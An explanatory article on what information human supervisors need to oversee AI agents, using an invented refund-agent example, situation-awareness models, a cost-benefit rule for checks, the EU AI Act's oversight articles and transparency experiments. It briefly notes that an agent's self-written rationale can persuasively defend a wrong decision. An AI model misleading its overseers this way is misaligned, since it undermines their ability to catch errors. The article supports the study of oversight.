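# What information a human needs to supervise an AI agent's decisions

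## The supervisor's task and four kinds of information

An *agent* is an AI system that acts on someone's behalf, taking several steps towards a goal rather than only giving answers. The *supervisor* is the person responsible for approving, correcting or stopping the agent's actions, before, during or after the work. Supervisors rarely redo the work, since they usually use an agent to save that labour, so they judge from what the display shows them. Researchers have long studied which information improves that judgement, at first with aircraft and industrial plants and more recently with agents built on language models.

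### How an agent differs from a single answer

Agents have no agreed definition, as Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges, but most current ones are built in the same basic way. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on security rules for agents, describes an agent as a loop. A language model receives the task and a history of everything done so far, then either picks the next tool or declares the task complete. A tool is a function that fetches information, such as reading an email, or changes something in the world, such as making a bank transfer. A control program runs the tool, adds the result to the history and starts the next round.

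A person checking a single answer can compare it with the question and discard it if it is wrong. An agent's work is harder to check this way because each step builds on earlier ones. If the agent opens the wrong customer's record at step two, it may carry out steps three to nine correctly and still produce the wrong outcome, and a person who looks only at step nine will not notice the mistake.

Some steps also cannot be undone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If such actions were spread evenly, a 125-step task would contain one. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that emergency stops and rollbacks, the usual remedies when software goes wrong, may fail against irreversible actions.

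The supervisor may also be away while the agent works. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the median stretch of work without a human lasted about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 the longest 0.1% of stretches lasted more than 45 minutes. A supervisor who returns after such a stretch has to reconstruct what happened. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the same difficulty in industrial control rooms. Operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, and anyone who had to take over quickly could act only on minimal information.

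### The choices, and when they arise

A supervisor can let the agent proceed, ask it a question, correct it or stop it. Intervening can be the wrong choice. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a test of how well failures can be caught and diagnosed, has the supervisor choose whether to proceed or intervene before every irreversible action. According to its instructions, letting a mistake through counts against the supervisor, and so does interrupting an agent that was going to succeed. The supervisor in that test is another AI model, but a human can make the same two errors.

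Before the work, the supervisor sets the goal and may approve a plan. During the work, the supervisor watches and interrupts, or answers when the agent pauses for permission. Afterwards, the supervisor inspects the result and perhaps repairs damage. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) reproduces an old scale of automation by Sheridan and Verplank, which has separate levels for a computer that acts only if the human approves, one that gives the human time to stop it, and one that acts and then reports. Tsamados and colleagues note that Sheridan and Verplank themselves came to put less weight on the scale. The distinction between those levels still matters because the timing of a decision determines which errors a person can catch. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that someone who approves a general plan cannot catch a mistake in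 the details of one command, and that if the agent asks only after an irreversible act, the exchange is "notification rather than control".

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that when an agent takes a long chain of actions, a human cannot approve each one, and recommends human decisions at points chosen by risk, reversibility and sensitivity. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, gives a simple rule for choosing such points: the agent should call a human if its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a set budget.

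Such a rule would miss many of the reasons people intervene. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 software developers who use agents. The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was taking the wrong direction (65%), followed by a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) and changes beyond the request (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. The developers were volunteers reporting on their own behavior, so the results show why they remember intervening, which may differ from when they should have.

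### An invented example: the refund agent

Supervisors usually see some form of *trace*, a record of the agent's plan, actions and explanations. In Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent works in a web browser, the trace consists of plan steps with summaries, a live view of the browser and a series of screenshots, according to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). A trace can hold four kinds of information relevant to the decision. A hypothetical example, with made-up figures, helps distinguish them.

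A shop that sells kitchen equipment uses an agent to settle refund requests. The agent can read messages, look up orders, consult the shop's refund rules and pay money. A customer writes that her coffee machine arrived with a cracked water tank. Forty minutes later, the supervisor returns from a meeting and finds a one-line request to approve a €240 refund. The shop will struggle to recover the money once it is paid. With only that line, the supervisor can either trust the agent or redo the case from the beginning.

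*Situation information* covers the agent's goal, what it has done so far, the current state and the step it intends next. Here the goal is to settle the complaint under the shop's rules. The agent has read the message, opened an order from March and written to tell the customer that her money is on its way. The order shows that a colleague has already refunded €60 for late delivery, and the next step is to pay €240 to the customer's card. From this, a supervisor can see that the shop is about to return a total of €300 on a €240 machine. The same information would reveal a wrong recipient or a payment that nobody requested. It also shows that if the supervisor stops the payment, somebody will have to write to the customer again. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) calls for people to be able to foresee the effects of an intervention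 as well as decide whether to make one.

Suppose instead that the sum and the card are both right. The supervisor might still find a mistake in the agent's *rationale*, meaning the reasons it gives for a choice, including the alternatives it rejected. The agent might explain that the rules grant a full refund for goods damaged in transit, and that it decided against asking for a photograph because the customer has bought from the shop for years. But the shop's rules require a photograph for any refund above €200, so the rejected alternative shows that the agent misapplied them. A supervisor should still read a rationale with some caution, because the agent writes it and can defend a bad decision well.

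*Agent confidence* is the agent's stated or computed probability that a step or result is right. Suppose the customer bought the same model twice, in March for €240 and in June for €180, and her message does not mention which machine broke. The display shows 97% for the agent's reading of the rules and 55% for its choice of order. The supervisor still doesn't know which order is right, but can see that the €240 is almost as likely to be wrong as right, and that asking the customer would settle it. Agent confidence is separate from *reviewer confidence*, which is how sure the supervisor is of his or her own verdict. A supervisor can feel certain about a payment that the agent has marked as doubtful.

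A *failure indicator* is information that the agent is failing now, has failed before in similar cases, or is doing a task it doesn't do well. Perhaps the customer paid for part of the March order with a gift voucher, and the shop's records show that in 12 of the last 50 such orders the agent refunded the whole sum to the bank card instead of restoring the voucher. The agent could make this error while giving a sensible rationale and reporting 97% confidence, so the warning has to come from its record. Of the four kinds of information, failure indicators are the most likely to help with a silent failure, which is a wrong result with no outward sign of error.

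Real displays mix these kinds of information, and each takes time to read. A supervisor with two hundred refunds to review will not study all four kinds for every refund, so it matters how much each one improves the verdict.

### Accepting and rejecting

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, and its terms also apply to agents. *Overreliance* means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting or ignoring it when it is right.

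| | Supervisor accepts | Supervisor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent's output is right** | Appropriate acceptance: the customer gets the money the shop owes her | Underreliance: she waits, and the supervisor spends time on a sound refund |
| **Agent's output is wrong** | Overreliance: the shop pays out €300 on a €240 machine | Appropriate rejection: the supervisor stops the payment |

The table does not show whether a person who accepts a correct output relied on the agent or reached the same view alone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that counts of acceptance cannot separate the two. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments in the review had people decide for themselves first, then showed them the AI's advice and let them revise. Supervisors of agents usually see the agent's proposal before they have formed a view of the case, so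 results from this two-step design may not fully apply to them.

*Calibration* is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches the share of cases it gets right. About nine in ten of the refunds it marks at 90% should be correct. If only six in ten are, the scores encourage overreliance, and if the agent is right far more often than it states, they encourage underreliance. Even well-calibrated confidence scores may not be useful. An agent that is right in 80% of cases and marks every refund at 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the supervisor choose which refunds to check.

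Overreliance is an old worry, and it grows as automation improves. Bainbridge, citing experiments on vigilance, argued that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. She also argued that operators will not monitor a system well if it has run acceptably for a long time, and that making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. *Automation bias* is the related tendency to favour an automated recommendation over one's own assessment or over contrary evidence. Tsamados and colleagues also expect trust to rise the longer a system has performed well.

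### How studies measure success

The most direct measure is accuracy, meaning how often people accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. Sixteen of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed reported the accuracy of final decisions. This figure alone can mislead. Suppose an agent gets 90 of 100 refunds right. A supervisor who approves everything scores 90% but catches no errors. A supervisor who stops 8 wrong refunds and 12 right ones scores only 86%, but the shop loses money on two refunds instead of ten. Which supervisor does better depends on how much harm a wrong payment does compared with a delayed one. Readers can work this out when studies report overreliance and underreliance separately, but only 13 of the 22 experiments did so for overreliance and 8 for underreliance.

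Time matters because a display that improves verdicts but doubles the minutes per case may not be worth having. Workload is the effort the task takes, and researchers often measure it by asking people to rate how mentally demanding the work was. Workload can differ from time, since a person may reach a verdict quickly and still find the work exhausting.

Some studies also test *situation awareness*, which is how well a person perceives what is happening, understands what it means and predicts what will happen next. Researchers often pause the task, hide the display and ask questions that have right answers. In the refund case, they might ask how much the shop has already paid back on the order, whether the new payment fits the rules, and what the agent will do after approval. Good answers show that the information reached the supervisor, but not that the supervisor then decided well, so the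 questions work best alongside a count of correct verdicts.

Many studies measure whether participants trust the AI or like the display. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested how useful such ratings are. Participants saw photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer, sometimes a wrong one, and explained it either with four photographs of meals it treated as similar or with a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. People spotted the AI's errors better with the example photographs. But they preferred the ingredient lists and trusted them more, so anyone choosing between the displays by questionnaire would have picked the one with which people missed more errors.

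The task involved single answers about food, so it does not show which explanation would suit a supervisor of agents. But the gap between ratings and performance is reason enough not to substitute one for the other. Raees and Papangelis give another reason: people can place high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them. Ratings still have a use. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that trust and preference may predict whether people will pay attention to an explanation at all.

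## Models and rules that say what a supervisor should be told

The questions researchers use to test situation awareness come from a theory that the engineer Mica Endsley published in 1995, with pilots and other operators of fast-changing systems in mind. Researchers for the US Army later adapted the theory to agents, and a later European Union law lists what overseers must be able to understand. These models and rules rest on arguments about what a person would need to decide well. They largely agree that a supervisor should understand what the agent is doing, but agree much less on whether the supervisor should hear about its past failures. They also offer little guidance on when information is worth the time it takes to read.

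### Endsley's three levels

Endsley described situation awareness as a state of knowledge about a changing environment. It has three levels, which are *perception* of the relevant elements, *comprehension* of what they mean together, and *projection* of what will happen in the near future. In the refund case, the supervisor perceives the earlier €60 payment by noticing it in the order history. They comprehend what it means when they add it to the proposed €240 and see that the total exceeds the price of the machine. They reach projection when they realise that the shop will struggle to get the money back after approval.

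Each level depends on the one below it, so the theory is useful for working out why a supervisor missed an error. If the supervisor never saw the €60, the display should put it next to the new payment. If the supervisor saw both figures but didn't connect them, a line comparing the total refunded with the price would help more than a longer order history. If the supervisor understood the total but assumed the bank could recall the payment, the display should mark the payment as irreversible.

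Endsley's theory does not account separately for a second decision-maker. An agent, unlike a pilot's altimeter, has plans, so its supervisor has to follow both the case and what the agent is doing about it.

### The SAT model

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, applied Endsley's idea to the displays of agents such as robots and planning software. Its Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model sets out what a display must provide so that a person can perceive, understand and foresee what the agent is doing.

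At level 1, the display shows the agent's current state, its goals and intentions, and the action it proposes. Level 2 covers the agent's reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers what the agent predicts will happen, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain those predictions are. For the refund agent, level 1 would include the proposal to pay €240 to the customer's card to settle her complaint. Level 2 would include the rule on goods damaged in transit and the customer's long history with the shop. Level 3 would include the prediction that the payment will close the complaint, and the probability that it will.

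The levels correspond closely to situation information and rationale, but only loosely to agent confidence. Chen and colleagues attached uncertainty to predictions, but an agent can be just as unsure about the past. The refund agent's 55%, for example, is about which of two machines broke, a past event. A designer who followed the model exactly might display doubt about the forecast and omit the doubt about the order, which is more useful. A later paper on the model, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), still places uncertainty at level 3, but it describes a robot display that also marks doubt about what the robot has perceived around it, using a halo around the relevant icon.

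Unlike Endsley's levels, the SAT levels don't have to build on each other. Chen and colleagues give the example of an operator in a hurry, who may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome to decide well enough. Skipping the reasoning can save the operator time because it is often the longest thing on the screen.

Chen and colleagues expected transparency to work through trust, but not always by raising it. A display that reveals an agent is unreliable should lower trust in it. The aim is trust that matches the agent's reliability, so that people accept accurate suggestions and override inaccurate ones. Their list of possible results also includes one that a simple choice between accepting and rejecting leaves out, in which the agent is wrong, the operator steps in, and the operator's correction is wrong too. Information that reveals a problem may not be enough to solve it.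 For example, a supervisor who stops the €240 refund and pays €180 for the other machine, without asking the customer, may have replaced one error with another.

They also expected that more information would increase the supervisor's workload, because there would be more to read. They thought designers could partly offset this by having the computer calculate the chance of success and by combining several facts in one graphic.

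Chen and colleagues drew on John Lee's 2012 proposal that a display should show a system's purpose, process and performance, together with the history of all three. Performance here includes, for example, an unmanned vehicle's tendency to be unreliable on a certain kind of terrain. But the description of the three SAT levels leaves out the history. The likelihood of failure at level 3 could reflect the agent's record, though the model does not require the agent to calculate it that way. A display could therefore satisfy all three levels without warning the supervisor about the refund agent's trouble with gift vouchers.

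### Two-way communication

In the 2014 model, information passes from the agent to the person. The 2018 paper extends it to communication in both directions, on the grounds that agents are becoming more like teammates than tools. The agent should also show what it infers the person is doing, and the person should be able to correct it. One of the paper's examples is a robotic mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Its display shows what it has inferred about the soldiers' actions, so they can see whether it has misread them. The researchers planned to add controls that would let soldiers change the priority of the robot's constraints.

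The same paper describes an agent that tells its operator it planned around three constraints. The operator knows from an intelligence report that one of them doesn't matter and tells the agent to ignore it. Without the agent's account of its reasoning, the operator might never have realised that a better plan was available. Similarly, the agent handling the refund might hold back a payment because the customer hasn't sent a photograph, while the supervisor knows that the courier has already admitted to damaging the whole delivery. The supervisor can then waive the photograph instead of rejecting the agent's work, but only if the agent has said that it assumed a photograph was required, and not just that the claim lacks evidence.

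Joseph Lyons, a researcher with the US Air Force, had already proposed a model with a two-way element in *Being Transparent about Transparency* (2013). In his account, a robot should tell the human its purpose, its current task, the analysis behind its decisions and the conditions in its environment. It should also tell the human how the two of them have divided the work, and what it has inferred about the human's state, such as stress or overload.

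The division of work is Lyons's most useful addition for supervisors. If the supervisor assumes that the agent checks for gift vouchers, but the agent's instructions leave that check to the supervisor, nobody does it. A display could clearly show the agent's goal, reasons and forecast without revealing this gap. Lyons also included the robot's capabilities and errors in the information about its task, so his model covers failures more explicitly than the three SAT levels do. However, an agent's report of an error it has noticed is different from a record of errors that people discovered afterwards.

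A shorter list requires agents to be observable, predictable and directable. In 2016 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, named poor performance on these among the barriers to human trust in autonomous systems, according to the 2018 paper. Observability means the person can see what the agent is doing and shares its understanding of the situation. Predictability means the person can anticipate the agent's next step well enough to plan around it. Directability, as Chen and colleagues describe it, means the person can change the agent's assumptions and guide how it solves the problem.

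The first two requirements overlap with the SAT model. Directability concerns what the supervisor can do. A display can be thorough and still useless if the supervisor cannot act on it. If the refund agent explains every step but offers only an "approve" button, its supervisor can only watch. The Board also listed poor auditability, which means that people cannot easily check afterwards what the system did. An audit is one way for an organisation to collect the record of failures that these models mostly leave out.

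### Epistemic access

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, approached the problem through moral responsibility. Their group included philosophers, lawyers, psychologists and computer scientists. They took the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argued that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person meets four conditions:

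- *Causal power*: the person can really change what the system does, or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives no such power.
- *Epistemic access*: the person has sufficient knowledge of the situation in which he or she must decide.
- *Self-control*: the person can choose an action and carry it through, which requires staying attentive.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to do the job properly.

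Epistemic access is the condition that bears most directly on what a display should contain. It includes knowing what the system is doing, what state it is in, what risks and benefits are possible, which interventions are available, what each would lead to and which result would be best. That goes further than SAT level 3, where the forecast concerns the agent's own plan. The refund agent's supervisor also needs a forecast of what happens after pressing "stop". The case might return to a queue that nobody reads until Monday, and the customer might hear nothing until then. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on co-design workshops and job-design theory to offer its own interface advice, which it finds aligns with the four conditions and extends them with principles of work design.

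Epistemic access depends on the supervisor, so the same screen can provide it to one person and not to another. Sterz and colleagues say that training and expertise in the subject improve it, while exhaustion and time pressure reduce it. They also warn that seeing the system's output first can draw a person's attention to information that agrees with that output. This suggests that the order of information on a display may matter as well as its content.

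The paper discusses past errors mainly as material for training. People who see a system's errors in training can become better at recognising them later. The paper's definition of epistemic access would also cover a warning about past errors on the display, if the supervisor needs one to decide, but it doesn't single out such a warning. Training alone has a weakness with agents, because a developer can replace the underlying model, and the new model may make different errors from those supervisors learned to recognise.

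Knowledge and power also seem to affect each other. In the drone-crash experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This doesn't establish that they knew less, but it supports the paper's advice that designers should give overseers a real chance to prevent a bad outcome along with better information.

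The main weakness of the definition is the word "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues kept it vague on purpose, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool require different levels of knowledge to oversee. They accept that an overseer can be unsure or ignorant about some things and still know enough. But a designer can't use this definition to decide whether to add one more panel to a screen.

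### When information is worth having

Some simple arithmetic can make "sufficient" more definite. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the error, *L* the loss if the error goes through, and *c* the cost of the check. A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c.

The left side is the loss that an average check prevents. In a hypothetical shop, a refund agent gets 10% of its cases wrong. A check finds 80% of the errors, each missed error costs the shop $200, and each check takes $5 of the supervisor's time. An average check prevents 10% × 80% × $200 = $16 of losses. The shop therefore gains $11 per check on average, so the supervisor should check every refund.

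Suppose the display also shows a risk signal, such as a warning that the customer paid partly by voucher. The signal splits the refunds into a safe group (80% of cases, with a 2.5% error rate) and a risky group (20% of cases, with a 40% error rate). The overall error rate is still 10%. A check in the safe group prevents only $4 of losses and costs $5, so it isn't worth making. In the risky group it prevents $64, for a net gain of $59. If the supervisor checks only the risky group, the average gain across all refunds is 20% × $59 = $11.80.

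| Policy for 1,000 refunds | Checks | Errors found | Errors missed | Losses prevented | Cost of checks | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every refund | 1,000 | 80 | 20 | $16,000 | $5,000 | $11,000 |
| Check only the risky fifth | 200 | 64 | 36 | $12,800 | $1,000 | $11,800 |
| Check a random fifth | 200 | 16 | 84 | $3,200 | $1,000 | $2,200 |

The signal is worth only 80 cents per refund to a supervisor who would otherwise have checked everything. If it cost more than that to produce and read, the shop would be better off without it. It is worth far more to a supervisor who has time for only 200 checks, because choosing them by the signal gains the shop $11,800, compared with $2,200 for choosing them at random. Most supervisors of busy agents are probably closer to the supervisor with limited time.

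Checking only the risky group also lets through 16 more errors than checking everything. That is acceptable if an error costs $200. If an error costs more than $250, checking the safe group saves more than it costs, and the supervisor should return to checking every case. Sterz and colleagues suggest a similar selection for hiring, where software would set aside the applicants whose evaluation was obviously fair and leave the rest to a person. A wrongly rejected applicant may lose much more than a shop that overpays a customer, so dividing cases this way could be sensible for refunds but careless for hiring.

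The four kinds of information affect different terms:

- Situation information helps the supervisor estimate *L*, since it shows how much money is moving, to whom, and whether anyone can reverse the payment. It also lowers *c* by sparing the supervisor from reconstructing the history.
- A rationale mainly affects *d*. It can direct the supervisor to the step that needs checking, although a persuasive defence of a wrong decision could make the error harder to find.
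- Agent confidence informs *p* for the case at hand, provided that it is well calibrated.
- A failure indicator informs *p* too, often for a whole type of case. It can therefore correct the estimate when the agent is confidently wrong. If it names the usual error, it also raises *d*.

These effects interact. Suppose a better summary halves the cost of a check to $2.50. Checking every refund then gains $13.50 per case, and even the safe group is worth checking, so the risk signal no longer changes what the supervisor does. Or suppose a fuller rationale raises *d* from 80% to 90%. For an average refund, that prevents another $2 of losses, which doesn't justify $3 of extra reading. In the risky group it prevents another $8, so the shop should show the fuller rationale for risky refunds and a short one for the rest.

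The rule leaves out the harm a supervisor does by stopping correct refunds. If each check has a 5% chance of blocking a correct refund, and each such mistake costs $20 in delay and apologies, checking everything gains $10.10 per refund and checking only the risky fifth gains $11.68, so selective checking looks better than it did without this harm. The calculation also assumes that the supervisor is equally good at finding errors in the risky and safe groups, which may not be true if errors in the safe group are rare and subtle.

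A more serious problem is that the error rates can change. Checks in the safe group become worthwhile once its error rate passes about 3.1%, not far above the current 2.5%. A supervisor who never looks at that group will not notice the change, particularly if the failures are silent. Checking a few safe cases at random loses an average of one dollar per case, but it shows whether the signal still works.

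### Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties for *high-risk* systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name, from the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's *Article 13* page sets out what the provider must tell the deployer in the instructions for use, and its *Article 14* page sets out what the people who oversee the system must be able to understand and do.

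The Act doesn't use the four kinds of information as categories, but its requirements can be arranged under them.

| Kind of information | What the provider must disclose (Article 13) | What the overseer must be able to do (Article 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Situation information | The system's intended purpose; where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret its logs | Monitor the system's operation |
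| Rationale | Where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output | Interpret the output correctly |
| Agent confidence | The tested level of accuracy for the system, with no explicit demand for a score in each case | Interpret the output correctly |
| Failure indicator | Known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce accuracy or create risks; when appropriate, performance for particular groups of people | Understand the system's capacities and limitations; detect and address anomalies and unexpected performance |

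Article 14 also requires that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. Article 14's general duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so what a display must contain depends on the case.

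Article 13 gives more weight to failure indicators than the SAT levels do. A provider that knows its system performs poorly on a certain kind of input must disclose this if it could affect the expected accuracy. But the warning goes into instructions that the deployer receives in advance, and a supervisor with a payment waiting for approval may never have opened them. The Article also doesn't expressly require a running count of errors in the deployer's own cases, so the shop would have to keep its own record of voucher errors.

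Sterz and colleagues criticise Article 14 as a loose collection of items, some as concrete as a stop button and others as broad as understanding a system's limitations. They also note that the list covers the system's output but not its input, though Article 13 does mention specifications for input data, when appropriate. The input matters a great deal in the refund case because the customer's message doesn't identify which machine broke, and a supervisor could miss that even if they understood the proposed payment perfectly. The duty to make a safe halt possible is also harder to meet for an agent than for a system that gives single answers, because stopping a refund agent that has already promised the money leaves the customer with a false promise.

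These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them without changing the wording of Articles 13 and 14. They will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law (Annex I). The regulation's stated reasons for the delay are late technical standards and the slow creation of national bodies and procedures. Systems already on the market before those dates generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

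The new regulation also explicitly requires the original provider of a system to disclose "known limitations and failure modes" to a company that takes over the role of provider, for instance by adapting the system for a high-risk use. This duty doesn't require the original provider to inform the supervisor directly, though the new provider could use the information to write better instructions.

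Many agents will fall outside these rules, and a shop's refund agent probably would. The boundary was still under discussion in May 2026, when the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The law firm Hogan Lovells reads the draft as potentially covering general-purpose products, including agents, if their documentation doesn't consistently limit or exclude high-risk uses. The firm adds that a provider can't avoid the high-risk classification merely by putting a human in charge of oversight.

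### Whether people will use the information

Article 14 requires providers to *enable* people to understand and intervene, but those people may still not do so. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats testing for effective oversight as a problem in its own right. Similarly, the SAT model predicts that the right information will produce well-matched trust, which will then produce better decisions, but each step could fail. A supervisor may not read the forecast, or may read it and approve anyway because the last hundred approvals caused no trouble.

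Sterz and colleagues report that studies have found inconsistent benefits from training overseers and from showing confidence scores, and that linking particular design features to their four conditions still needs considerable empirical research. They also point out that turning to other work can be rational when a system performs reliably, so the lapse in monitoring that Bainbridge described is not necessarily carelessness.

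In the refund calculation, *d* covers everything that theory can't settle. The 80% was an assumption about how people behave in front of a particular display, and the real figure has to come from observation. If the supervisor approves out of habit without reading the trace, *d* is zero, and each check costs the shop $5 and prevents nothing.

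## Experiments that show the agent's situation, reasoning and forecasts in layers

Experimenters can measure how much a display helps by giving people the same agent with more or less information about it and counting how often they catch its errors. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory began doing this in the mid-2010s, adding the three levels of the SAT model to a screen as layers. Their results mostly favoured fuller displays. In several later experiments on similar tasks, however, a fuller display helped people accept good advice but did little to help them reject bad advice.

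### The common design

In these experiments, the simplest display shows only the agent's plan or current status. The next one adds its reasons. Fuller ones add what the agent predicts will happen, how uncertain it is, or both. The agent stays the same, so the researchers can attribute differences in people's answers to the display. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, found five studies that used this design.

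In some of these experiments, every participant uses all the displays. This requires fewer participants, because the researchers can compare each person's results across displays, but what someone learns from one display can carry over to the next. In others, each group uses only one display, which avoids the carry-over. If the study is small, though, the researchers may mistake a difference between the groups for an effect of the displays.

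The layers are nearly always cumulative, so a display with forecasts also shows the agent's reasoning. Such experiments can measure what forecasts add to the reasoning, but not how forecasts would work without it. They therefore leave open the SAT model's suggestion that an operator in a hurry can skip the reasoning. According to Bhaskara, nobody had tested that suggestion as of 2017.

### A robot's display, layer by layer

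The Autonomous Squad Member, the Army's robotic mule for infantry squads, has one of the best-documented displays of this kind. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* describes an experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues (2017) that built up the display in four steps.

1. The first display shows where the robot is, where it is going and what resources it has left. It also shows what the robot has perceived around it and what it takes the soldiers to be doing.
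2. The second adds an icon for the robot's main "motivator", which is the consideration that currently matters most to its choice of action, such as saving time or saving resources.
3. The third adds predictions of how long the journey will take and how much the chosen action will cost in resources. One red block next to an icon stands for low use of a resource, two for moderate use and three for severe use.
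4. The fourth adds uncertainty. A solid block followed by a faint one means that the robot will certainly use a little of the resource and may use a moderate amount. A large, faint area around a hazard icon means that the robot knows only roughly where the hazard is.

Suppose the robot leaves its path to go around an obstacle. With the first display, a soldier can see the detour but has to guess the reason. The second shows that the robot is trying to save time. The third shows that the detour will use a moderate amount of battery, and the fourth might show that it could use more. A soldier who knows that the squad will need the battery that evening has grounds to object.

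Participants in the experiment used all four displays, in varied order, while watching a virtual landscape for threats. When the robot met an obstacle, the simulation paused and participants answered questions about the robot's status, its reasoning and what would happen next. They did better on the questions about reasoning and what would happen next when the display included predictions than when it stopped at reasons. The effects were modest, with the choice of display accounting for about 6% of the variation in reasoning scores. Scores on the robot's current status did not differ between displays, and adding information about uncertainty brought no further improvement. Workload stayed about the same across the displays.

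People predicted the robot's future better with the third display, which is not very surprising, since it showed them much of the answer. It is more interesting that they also understood the robot's reasons better. Both displays contained those reasons, so the forecasts apparently helped people make sense of them. But the participants never had to approve or stop anything, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have made better decisions.

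### The early study of the squad robot

An earlier experiment on the same robot found much less. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) analysed data from 45 college students in three groups of 15. The students watched a vehicle icon move along a fixed route in six scenarios and answered questions such as which resources were in good condition and which had last gone down. They answered each question 18 times.

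The first group saw four icons for the robot's resources, coloured green, yellow or red. The second group also saw map zones marking, for example, where the enemy might be shelling or where the ground was hard to cross. The third group saw all of this with uncertain zones made fainter, plus a second set of icons showing the robot's forecast of the resources it would have left at the end of the route.

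All three groups had enough information to answer five of the eight questions. Boyce and colleagues dropped one of the five for statistical reasons and tested the other four together. The groups differed overall by more than chance would usually produce (p = 0.014). But their average scores on those questions were close, at 78.2%, 78.4% and 76.0%, and follow-up comparisons showed no significant difference on any single question. Boyce and colleagues also compared the second and third groups on six questions and found practically no difference (p = 0.978).

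One question did show a large gap, but Boyce and colleagues left it out of the comparison of all three groups. When asked why the robot's resources had gone down, the first group scored 31%, the second 86% and the third 79%. The first group's display didn't include the reason, so the only right answer was "I don't know", and the researchers decided it was unfair to score people on this. In other studies of this kind, too, a group may do badly on a question about the agent only because its screen left out the answer.

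Afterwards the students said which parts of the display they had found useful. In the second group, 11 of 15 named the hazard zones. In the third group only 3 of 15 did, while 12 named the icons for current resources, the most basic information on the screen. Nobody named the icons for predicted resources. Many students seem to have responded to the added layer by relying on the basic icons and paying less attention to the zones that had helped the second group, rather than simply reading more. These are self-reports from a small sample, and Boyce and colleagues considered the experiment better suited to a pilot for later work.

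### IMPACT: choosing between two plans

The Army programme's clearest evidence about decisions comes from IMPACT, a project on software that plans missions for several unmanned vehicles at once. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had students direct such vehicles with help from a simulated agent. For each mission, the agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a fallback. The students received four intelligence messages, two of them relevant to the task. They then weighed the commander's wishes, the state of the vehicles and the surroundings, and chose a plan.

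The basic display showed only the plan, such as which boat should search which sector. The second display used a text box and a chart to show how speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities had led to the recommendation. The third added projections and warnings such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed", with faint icons for the uncertain parts. Each participant used all three displays.

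Bhaskara reports how often participants accepted Plan A when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. The figures below for the basic display are calculated from the gains of 11 and 12 percentage points that the review gives for adding reasons.

| Display | Accepted a right plan | Rejected a wrong plan |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons, and projections with uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

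Showing the agent's reasons helped people judge both right and wrong plans. The third display, which added projections and uncertainty together, made almost no difference when the plan was right but helped considerably when it was wrong. Response times and workload stayed about the same. Bhaskara credits the statements of uncertainty with making people question bad recommendations. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the projections.

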